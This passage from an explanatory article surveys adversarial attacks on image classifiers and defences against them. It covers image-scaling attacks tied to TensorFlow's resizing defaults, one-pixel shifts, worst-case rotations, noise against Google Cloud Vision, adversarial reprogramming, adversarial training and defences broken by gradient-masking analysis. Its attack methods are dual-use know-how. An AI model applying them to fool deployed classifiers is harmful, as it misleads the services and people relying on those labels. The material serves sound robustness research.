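|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, default settings | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Altered, default settings | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Unaltered, anti-aliasing on | 85.0% | 0.2% |
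| Altered, anti-aliasing on | 82.1% | 0.3% |

With the default settings, the network recognised the hidden pictures as reliably as ordinary ones. Since the attacker chooses the hidden picture, this is in effect a targeted attack that works nearly every time on labels the network classifies accurately. It requires no gradients and no queries.

The attack works only at the input size the attacker planned for. VGG16, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, never returned the hidden picture's label. Its accuracy on the large pictures still fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because fragments of the hidden pictures remained after shrinking. Lohn also showed that one file can hide a different picture for each of two networks. His example shows a sloth at full size, a shark when shrunk for Inception v3 and a boat when shrunk for VGG16.

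The altered pixels form a regular grid, which a person can find by zooming in. A program can also detect them because they produce a conspicuous pattern in a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into repeating waves.

### Current defaults and how to change them

TensorFlow's two main resizing functions both default to bilinear scaling without anti-aliasing, according to their most recent documentation (July 2024 for `tf.image.resize` and December 2025 for `tf.keras.ops.image.resize`). A developer can turn anti-aliasing on by setting `antialias=True` in either function, or by using `tf.image.resize` in area mode, which always anti-aliases. In `tf.image.resize`, `antialias=True` has no effect on nearest-neighbour scaling, so a developer who uses that mode needs a different one to get anti-aliasing.

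TensorFlow's `tf.keras.utils.load_img`, which opens an image file and can resize it, used nearest-neighbour scaling by default as of March 2026. It relies on Pillow, a separate imaging library. In the version Quiring and colleagues examined, Pillow widened the window in proportion to the shrinking factor in every mode except nearest-neighbour. Choosing bilinear scaling in `load_img` should therefore protect much better than the same mode does in `tf.image.resize` with its default settings.

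Lohn found that OpenCV, a popular imaging library, was also vulnerable by default. PyTorch's standard image tools were less exposed in 2020 because they used Pillow. The choice of library could make a real difference at that time, but only through the resizing code.

Protection has modest drawbacks. In Lohn's test, anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two points, and it can be far slower for large images. Quiring and colleagues found that area scaling took little time compared with the time VGG19 needed to classify the picture.

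They also designed attacks against area scaling. These always produced the target label, but they had to overwrite so much of the source image that the hidden picture was visible every time. One version typically changed about half of the pixels.

Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter for systems that must keep a vulnerable mode. It replaces each pixel the software will read with the median of its neighbours. With TensorFlow's modes, the filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures.

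Better resizing leaves the network's own weaknesses in place. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) describes a black-box attack that targets the scaling method, its defence and the network together. Most existing scaling defences were ineffective against it. An attacker who can no longer hide a complete second picture can still make an ordinary adversarial example and adapt it to the resizing.

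In August 2020, Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said that no real attacks of this kind had come to light (TU Braunschweig, 2020).

### What TensorFlow's security policy covers

As of June 2026, the security policy in TensorFlow's code repository concerns attacks on the computer that runs a model. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or wrong labels.

The policy treats a model as a program. Anyone who loads an untrusted model should assume it can run any code on the machine, and should isolate it in a sandbox. TensorFlow's built-in server is for internal networks only, since by default it accepts connections from anywhere and runs whatever model it receives. The policy also doesn't count it as a vulnerability if one model uses up a shared server's resources.

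Input files are a separate risk, because a malformed file can exploit a programming error in the code that opens it. The policy lists PNG, BMP and GIF images, along with a few sound and data formats, as safe to process even when they come from strangers. It recommends a sandbox for all other formats. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is not on the list, so many image services would need a sandbox to follow the policy.

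TensorFlow accepts a problem as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use the policy describes as safe. A PNG file that lets an attacker run code through an ordinary model would probably qualify, but on a strict reading the same flaw in JPEG decoding would not. People report vulnerabilities through Google's Bug Hunters form, which requires a minimal example and an explanation of who could exploit the problem, what that person would gain and which security assumption the attack violates.

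Someone who has only fooled a model can't meet that last requirement, because the policy includes no assumption about correct labels. A PNG file that makes MobileNetV2 label a banana "toaster" is therefore very unlikely to count as a TensorFlow vulnerability. So the continued security fixes that Kuppala and Witcher announced are unlikely to make classifiers harder to fool.

A report about a fooled model should go to whoever can change the model or the code around it, such as the app's developer, the cloud provider or the publisher of the pretrained weights. It should include the original image file, because a screenshot or a compressed copy may destroy the perturbation. It should also give the model's version, the resizing method, the pixel scale and whether the model is quantised, since each can change the result.

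If the picture fools the classifier only because of resizing, the app's developer can fix the problem by changing one setting. TensorFlow's maintainers could change the default for everyone, but the behaviour matches the documentation, so asking them to do so would be proposing a safer default rather than reporting a vulnerability.

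## What other unusual inputs fool these classifiers?

The attacks on phone apps, road signs and cloud services mostly used computed changes to a recognisable picture. Classifiers also fail on pictures made without such computation, such as a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, and on computed pictures that show nothing a person would recognise. A photograph that happens to be off-centre isn't an adversarial example, even if the network mislabels it, because nobody altered it to cause the error.

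### Moving a picture by one pixel

A convolutional network scans the whole picture with the same small filters, so one would expect it to recognise a cat equally well anywhere in the frame. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on three pretrained networks from Keras and three from PyTorch. They took 1,000 random ImageNet validation images and compared each network's top label before and after a one-pixel change, which they made in four ways:

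- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved the cut by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the black area with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel.

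The table shows how often the top label changed under the first two methods.

| Network | Library | Cut moved | Small picture on black moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

These figures count every changed label, including changes from a wrong label to the right one. The changes weren't all between nearly tied labels. For the Keras ResNet-50 on a black canvas, the probability of the original top label moved by an average of nine percentage points. Neither library was steadier overall. Azulay and Weiss name Keras but not TensorFlow, so the Keras networks may not have run on TensorFlow.

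### Why the network notices the shift

The cause is subsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only every second value at several points. Suppose a filter responds to one small feature, such as an eye, in a row of seven positions, and the network later adds up the responses. The next table shows this feature in two positions, one pixel apart.

| Step | Feature at position 4 | Feature at position 3 |
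|---|---|---|
| Filter's response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (sum 1) |
| Response blurred instead | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second blurred value | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
| Only the values above 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 6, 0, 0 (sum 6) |

Without blurring, the feature disappears in one case and survives in the other. The same fault lets an attacker hide a picture from TensorFlow's resizing code, but here it occurs inside the network. Blurring first makes the two sums equal. But networks also contain units that pass on only values above a threshold, and in the last row such a unit makes the sums unequal again. Blurring before subsampling would fully fix the problem only if the rest of the network were linear.

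The losses build up with depth. In Inception-ResNet-v2, the subsampling steps combine to a factor of 60, so the architecture guarantees identical output only for shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss also trained extra output layers on the networks' intermediate values. When these used values from the earliest layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with values from deeper layers.

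Developers train the network on random crops of each photograph, but this makes it tolerate small shifts only in familiar compositions. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terrier photographs, for example, are close-ups with the face in the centre. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the test images most similar to the training images, but it changed the label of the least similar ones nearly 30% of the time.

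Networks with added blur still changed their label about 15% of the time when Azulay and Weiss moved a small picture on a black canvas. Shifting an image never changed the label given by a network with no subsampling. That network labelled about 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it would need too much computation for large photographs.

### Random rotations and the worst rotation

Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of shift to every image without looking for one that fooled the network. They therefore measured how often an ordinary change alters the label. An attacker can try many changes and keep the one that works. For $n$ pictures $x_k$ with correct labels $y_k$, and a set $\mathcal T$ of permitted transformations, the two error rates are

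$$E_{\text{average}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\big[\hat y(\tau(x_k))\ne y_k\big]\qquad E_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\big[\hat y(\tau(x_k))\ne y_k\big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. A picture that the network mislabels under one transformation out of 775 adds almost nothing to the average error, but it counts as a complete failure in the worst case.

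In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers on pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to about a tenth of their size. Their full search tried 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per picture. The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard training.

| How the researchers chose the transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
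|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 steps along the gradient | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a random transformation lowers accuracy by 13 points, and the worst one lowers it by 45. Under ten independent random transformations, 48% of pictures were classified correctly every time. If every picture had the same 37% chance of failing under each transformation, only about 1% would have passed all ten, so the failures must be concentrated in certain pictures.

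A gradient search is very effective for changing pixels, but it is hardly better than a single random guess at finding a rotation and shift that fool the classifier. A rotation with a shift has only three values to adjust, compared with hundreds of thousands in a pixel attack. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. The angles that fooled the ImageNet network were also scattered rather than in one continuous range. An attacker therefore does better with ten random tries, which need no access to the weights.

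Training can improve a classifier's average accuracy much more than its worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the ImageNet network's training, its accuracy under a random transformation rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its worst-case accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Adversarial training against pixel changes was no substitute, and on MNIST it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

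The study's published code for CIFAR-10 uses TensorFlow. Its ImageNet network came from tensorpack, a training library built on TensorFlow, but the published ImageNet code uses PyTorch.

### Random noise against Google Cloud Vision

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested the service with impulse noise, which sets a random selection of a picture's colour values to 0 or 255. They used no gradients or scores. They ran the tests on the service's public demonstration page on 7 April 2017, before the query attack that made it label skiers as a dog. They started at a noise density (the share of values selected) of 5% and raised it in steps of 5% until the service returned completely different labels.

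For 100 ImageNet pictures, the average noise density needed to change the service's labels was 14.25%, and 35% was always enough. The service labelled a teapot "biology" at 10% and an aeroplane "bird" at 20%. It stopped detecting faces in 40 portraits at an average density of 23.8%.

As with the handwritten digits, this noise is much larger than a computed perturbation. If the noise selects each colour value separately, a density of 14.25% pushes at least one of the three values to an extreme in about 37% of pixels. People could still recognise the objects, but they would easily notice the noise. Because the researchers stopped at the first success for each picture, 14.25% is the average density they needed, not an error rate.

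A filter that replaces noisy values with a weighted average of their neighbours restored mostly the original labels. Such a filter runs before the classifier, so Google could have added one without retraining anything. According to *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019), the service had become more robust to altered inputs by then but still labelled rotated pictures inconsistently. Here too, preprocessing the pictures restored mostly the original labels. The framework behind the service is unknown in both studies, and Google may have replaced the model since.

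### Unaltered photographs chosen for failure

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched a very large number of unaltered photographs for ones that classifiers get wrong. They used these to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's categories. They chose categories that are hard to confuse, so that errors would be serious, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle.

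For dragonflies, the selection went as follows:

1. They downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of wildlife.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten cuts of each photograph. If either network labelled any cut correctly, or gave the correct label a probability above 15%, they deleted the photograph. This left 8,925.
3. They limited each kind of confusion to 15 photographs, so that a single common mistake would not dominate the set. This left 1,452.
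4. They picked 80 clear photographs by hand.

Standard classifiers are right at least 90% of the time on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the 200 categories in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, DenseNet121 scored 2.2% and VGG16 scored 2.6%, although the researchers had used neither model to choose the photographs. They estimate that people would get about 90% of these photographs right. It is unknown which framework the researchers used to run the models.

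The low scores show that networks with different designs fail on the same photographs. The 2.2% doesn't estimate how often a classifier fails in daily use, because step 2 removed photographs that at least one network came close to getting right, including 89% of the dragonfly photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates and attributed many errors to misleading cues. Networks associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In different pictures, they labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. Training on four fifths of ImageNet-A didn't help with the remaining fifth, where accuracy stayed below 2%.

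A second set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 categories. A classifier must still return one of its labels, but low confidence could serve as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well confidence separated these pictures from ordinary ones, on a scale where guessing scores about 17% and perfect separation scores 100%. DenseNet121 scored 16%. Here too the researchers had selected the pictures, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence.

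### Confident labels for meaningless images

A classifier that can be confident about an object it has no category for may also be confident about a picture that shows no object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) built such pictures for AlexNet, using Caffe rather than TensorFlow.

Their main method imitates evolution and needs the network's scores but not its gradients. The program keeps the best picture found so far for each of the 1,000 labels. In each round it picks one of these, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new picture replaces the current best for any label on which it scores higher.

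In one version, the program changed individual pixel values, which produced images like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over all labels was 21.6%, but for 45 labels the network was at least 99% confident. In another version, the program evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns such as stripes, symmetrical shapes and repeated dots. After 5,000 generations, median confidence was 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs. Following the gradient from a nearly blank image produced a third kind of image, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

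The patterns were related to their labels. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People didn't recognise the objects, but could often see the connection once they knew the label. The program only had to include details that distinguished a label from the other 999, and could leave out the rest of the object. Repeating a detail usually raised AlexNet's confidence a little, which suggests that it relied more on parts than on overall shape.

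Nguyen and colleagues attribute the confidence to what a classifier learns. It estimates $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given a picture, but not $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself. Training sets the borders between labels, but each label's region extends far beyond any real photograph. A picture deep inside the "baseball" region therefore gets a high probability for that label, even if no camera has ever produced anything like it.

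About 64% of the regular patterns received the same top label from a second AlexNet with different starting weights. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the figure was about 19%, though an image counted as a match even if the second network was much less confident.

The researchers also retrained the networks with an extra label for fooling images. For ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For handwritten digits, evolved images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. The researchers suspect that regular patterns are easy to tell from photographs but hard to tell from digits.

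### A frame that makes a network count squares

Unlike the cases above, in which the network does its own task badly, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) describes a white-box attack that makes ImageNet networks do a different task without changing their weights. The weights of six networks, including Inception v3, came from TensorFlow-Slim, so this is a confirmed TensorFlow case.

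Their simplest task was to count squares. Each small picture was 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares, placed at random in a grid with room for 16. The researchers put it in the centre of a 299 by 299 picture and filled the surrounding frame with computed colours. They used the first ten ImageNet labels, which have nothing to do with counting, to stand for the numbers one to ten, so "great white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

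The frame has 88,105 pixels, or 264,315 adjustable values. With $\tilde X$ for the small picture on its large canvas, $W$ for the adjustable values and $M$ for a mask that is 0 in the centre and 1 elsewhere, the input is

$$X_{\text{adv}}=\tilde X+\tanh(W\odot M)$$

The tanh function keeps the frame within the network's input range of −1 to 1, and there is no other limit on its colours. To find $W$, the attack minimises

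$$-\log p\big(h(y)\mid X_{\text{adv}}\big)+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

where $y$ is the number of squares, $h(y)$ the label assigned to it, and $\lambda$ the weight of a penalty on large values. For a picture with three squares, the first term is the loss for "great white shark". The optimiser follows the gradient as in other white-box attacks, but it changes only the frame and uses new pictures at each step. For Inception v3 this took 100,000 steps.

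From then on the frame stays the same. The attacker pastes in a new picture, reads the label and looks up the number. The adversarial patch also works with many pictures, but it always produces the same label, whereas here the label depends on the squares. On 100,000 test pictures, Inception v3 counted correctly 99.93% of the time. The other tasks worked in the same way:

| Network | Squares | Handwritten digits | Digits with shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 |
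|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| Inception v4 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50 (version 2) | 99.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% | 58.6% |

The linear account of adversarial examples can't explain this. In a linear model, each label's score is a sum of one part from the squares and another from the frame. A new frame adds the same amount to a label's score whatever the squares show, so it could make "great white shark" more likely for every picture but couldn't change how the scores depend on the squares. The frame works only because the network mixes the two parts in later layers.

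Shuffling the digits' pixels removed any resemblance to a photograph but hardly affected accuracy, so the networks weren't just reusing what they had learned about the shapes of objects. Training still mattered, since with random weights Inception v3 reached only 45% accuracy on ordinary digits and four of the other five networks reached 10% to 19%, although ResNet-50 reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the random weights may simply have been badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) treats the effect of training as a central open question and cites a 2021 finding that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks.

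An adversarially trained Inception v3 was just as easy to reprogram to classify digits, reaching 97.5% accuracy. This is unsurprising, since its training covered small changes to photographs, and the frame is a large change around a digit. When the shuffled digit and the frame were hidden as faint noise in an ordinary photograph, the network still recognised digits, but less accurately.

Elsayed and colleagues warn that someone could use this attack to steal computing power, for instance by making a photo service solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The threat seems modest for these classifiers because the attack needed the network's weights, and someone who has those can run or fine-tune the network directly. They did not try the attack on a hosted service.

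### Do larger and newer networks fail less?

Larger networks do better on ImageNet-A. In a later revision that added more networks, Hendrycks and colleagues reported 2.2% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 6.1% for the deeper ResNet-152. DeiT, a vision transformer from 2020, scored 7.3% in its smallest version and 28.2% in its largest. Pretraining ResNet-50 on about ten times as many pictures raised its accuracy to 11.4%. These scores predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so current classifiers may score higher. Progress was slower on ImageNet-O, where the largest DeiT scored 24.8% and guessing scores about 17%.

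Sensitivity to small shifts has persisted in newer networks. In the Keras tests, the newer ResNet-50 changed its label more than twice as often as the older VGG16. Azulay and Weiss found that newer networks have sharper responses in their deep layers, which subsampling preserves less well. Six years later, *Lost in Translation* (2024) still described modern networks as having trouble with small, realistic transformations.

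Greater accuracy did not protect networks from reprogramming in 2018. Inception v4, one of the most accurate of the six networks tested, was the best at counting squares once reprogrammed. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images that fooled GoogLeNet, which makes fewer errors than AlexNet on real photographs. Those experiments used networks far smaller than today's, so they don't show whether current models are as easy to reprogram or as confident about meaningless patterns.

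## How much harder to fool can a classifier be made?

Adversarial training lowers a network's loss on the most damaging version of each photograph that an attacker could make within a set limit on changes, whereas ordinary training uses the photographs as they are. Researchers have proposed many other defences since 2013, and attackers have broken most of the well-known ones. In 2025, Awad and colleagues still called adversarial training the most reliable defence.

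### A minimum over weights of a maximum over changes

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathcal L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal D$ for the source of labelled pictures and $S$ for the allowed changes. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss on picture $x$ the most. The $\mathbb E$ averages this worst loss over all pictures. The minimum is the developer's problem of finding the weights that make the average as low as possible.

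Suppose an attacker may only brighten a picture, darken it or leave it alone, and a developer has to choose between two networks with these invented losses:

| Network | Unchanged | Brighter | Darker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training selects A because it has the lower loss on the unchanged picture, while adversarial training selects B because it has the lower worst-case loss. B does slightly worse when nobody attacks, and adversarially trained real networks usually do too.

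Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so the training approximates it with an attack. One round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run several steps of projected gradient descent on each picture, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures with respect to the weights.
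4. Shift the weights to lower that loss.
5. Move on to the next batch and make new adversarial examples, because the old ones were computed for different weights.

Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and step 2 finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell consistently during training.

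The method takes a lot of computation because each step of the attack needs another run of backpropagation. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for CIFAR-10, so each update of the weights took about eight runs instead of one. For MNIST they used 40 steps. The network must also be big enough. Very small networks trained this way ended up giving every picture the same label, though ordinary training had produced useful classifiers of the same size.

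### Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet in 2016. To limit the computation, they made each adversarial example with a single step towards the least likely label. They replaced 16 of the 32 pictures in each batch with adversarial examples and weighted these by 0.3 in the loss, so the clean pictures accounted for about three quarters of the total weight. They drew ε at random between 0 and 16 for each picture, because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to examples made with that value. The training ran on 50 machines.

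The next table gives top-1 accuracy for Inception v3 with and without this training.

| Attack used in the test | Training | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely label | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely label | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely label | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 1.5% |
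| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |

After training on one-step adversarial examples, the network lost less than four points of accuracy to the one-step attack at ε = 16, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. The training was nearly useless against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, without benefit, and suspected that much larger networks were needed. A somewhat deeper Inception benefited slightly more from the one-step training and lost less clean accuracy.

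They hoped that the network would at least resist black-box attacks, since iterative examples transfer poorly from one network to another.

### Label leaking

In another run, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 against the fast gradient sign method and tested it with the same method. The network correctly labelled 76.6% of clean pictures and 88.7% of those attacked with ε = 8, so the attack had apparently made the pictures easier to recognise.

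The fast method uses the correct label to compute how to change every pixel. The changes are simple and predictable, so a network that sees enough of them can learn to infer the label from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made from the same picture without it.

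An accuracy of 88.7% under attack is therefore no evidence of robustness. The effect disappeared when they used the least likely label instead, which doesn't reveal the right answer, or an iterative attack, whose patterns are less regular. They recommended testing with a method that never uses the true label. A tester can easily miss mild cases. When they rechecked an older MNIST network, they found that it leaked no more than 79 of 10,000 labels, too few to push accuracy under attack above clean accuracy for most attack budgets.

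### Gradient masking

Replacing the true label removes label leaking, but one-step training has a deeper flaw. The training loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its gradient becomes so misleading that the one-step attack produces harmless pictures. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the 2017 paper by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, showed that the second explanation largely applied to Kurakin's Inception v3.

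An invented example with one pixel value shows how this works. The value starts at 100, ε is 8, and the loss at nearby values is

| Pixel value | 92 | 96 | 99 | **100** | 101 | 104 | 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.30** | 0.28 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

At a pixel value of 100, the loss increases as the value falls, so the fast method lowers the pixel to 92 and reaches a loss of only 0.35. The loss is higher at 108, but it dips slightly before rising to that point. An attacker who first jumps to 104 is past the dip. The gradient there points towards higher pixel values, so the attacker follows it to 108 with the remaining four grey levels.

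Tramèr and colleagues turned this into an attack. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\eta),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'-(\epsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L(\theta,x',y_{LL})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $y_{LL}$ the least likely label. They tested 10,000 images with ε = 16 and α = 8. The ordinary one-step attack left the adversarially trained Inception v3 with 73.4% accuracy, and the version with a random step left it with 35.2%. It even did more damage than an attack that took two gradient steps (41.7%), so for this network a random direction was a better start than the gradient.

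The network also failed to resist black-box attacks. One-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v4 lowered its accuracy to 63.7%, ten points below its accuracy under the same attack with full access to its weights. Testing the network only with its own gradients would therefore have overestimated its robustness.

The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of its adversarial examples from other pretrained networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. The two ordinary networks in the next table are available in TensorFlow-Slim. The last column shows the worst result among 20 transferred attacks.

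| Network | Training | Clean | One-step attack, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | One-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ensemble | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

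Ensemble training helped against transferred examples, but white-box attacks with several steps were about as harmful as before. The last network in the table was the baseline defence in the NIPS 2017 contest. It came first in an early round, while its weights were secret, but did far worse once entrants could attack it directly.

### Two networks open to attack

Mądry and colleagues made classifiers still harder to fool by training on stronger attacks. They altered every picture in each batch, not just half, and always used several steps. They took the design of their CIFAR-10 network from TensorFlow's model repository. The table shows the network's accuracy at ε = 8.

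| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, white-box | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| 7 steps on a separately trained copy, transferred | 64.2% |
| 7 steps on an ordinary network, transferred | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% accuracy on clean pictures, so training for robustness lowered it by eight points. Attacks with more steps reduced accuracy more, and white-box attacks reduced it more than transferred ones, as one would expect from a network without gradient masking.

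On MNIST, the network labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the hardest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 77 grey levels compared with 8, is less demanding than it sounds because the digits are nearly pure black and white. An attacker can turn a black pixel (0) dark grey (0.3), but rounding every pixel to black or white undoes the change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that such rounding gives similar robustness without adversarial training, so the MNIST result is little evidence about photographs.

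The group then invited anyone to attack both networks. At first they published the training code but kept the weights secret. According to the project pages *mnist challenge* and *cifar10 challenge*, they released the MNIST network's weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 network's in December, and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks. The MNIST challenge accepted entries until May 2022.

In 2019 Gowal and colleagues reported that their attack, which targets each wrong label separately, led both leaderboards. It lowered accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10. Two years of public attacks had lowered the original accuracy figures by only one or two points. This is much better evidence of robustness than a defender's own tests, although the CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures.

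### Five signs of a masked gradient

Few other defences held up like that. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that held were Mądry's adversarial training and a related method with weaker claims.

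A defence can spoil the gradient in several ways. It may include an operation without a usable slope, such as rounding. It may change the picture at random before each classification, so that the gradient from one run doesn't fit the next. Or it may pass the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Athalye and colleagues list five test results that should make a reader suspicious:

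- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so it must have got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. An attacker allowed to move every value by half the scale can make any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.
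- Random guessing within the budget, for instance with 100,000 tries, finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack noticeably more successful.

The signs are rules of thumb, and a defence that shows none of them could still be weak. But they are easy to check, and several papers included evidence against their own defences. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its claimed accuracy under a white-box attack was 80% when combined with adversarial training, but the same paper reported that examples transferred from another network lowered it to 67%.

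The table compares four claims with what was left after Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for each defence.

| Defence | Pictures | Claimed accuracy under attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Best of five input filters | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
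| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |

Adversarial training without the encoding did better than the first result, keeping close to half its accuracy at the same ε of 8. Random resizing and padding was also the core of the second-placed defence in the NIPS contest. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random versions of an image as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out using expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle.

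### JPEG compression and other filters

Filtering the image before classification is attractive because it requires no changes to the network. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where many perturbations are. In Kurakin's tests of single transformations, it undid a large share of the iterative attacks, though those attacks hadn't been designed to survive compression.

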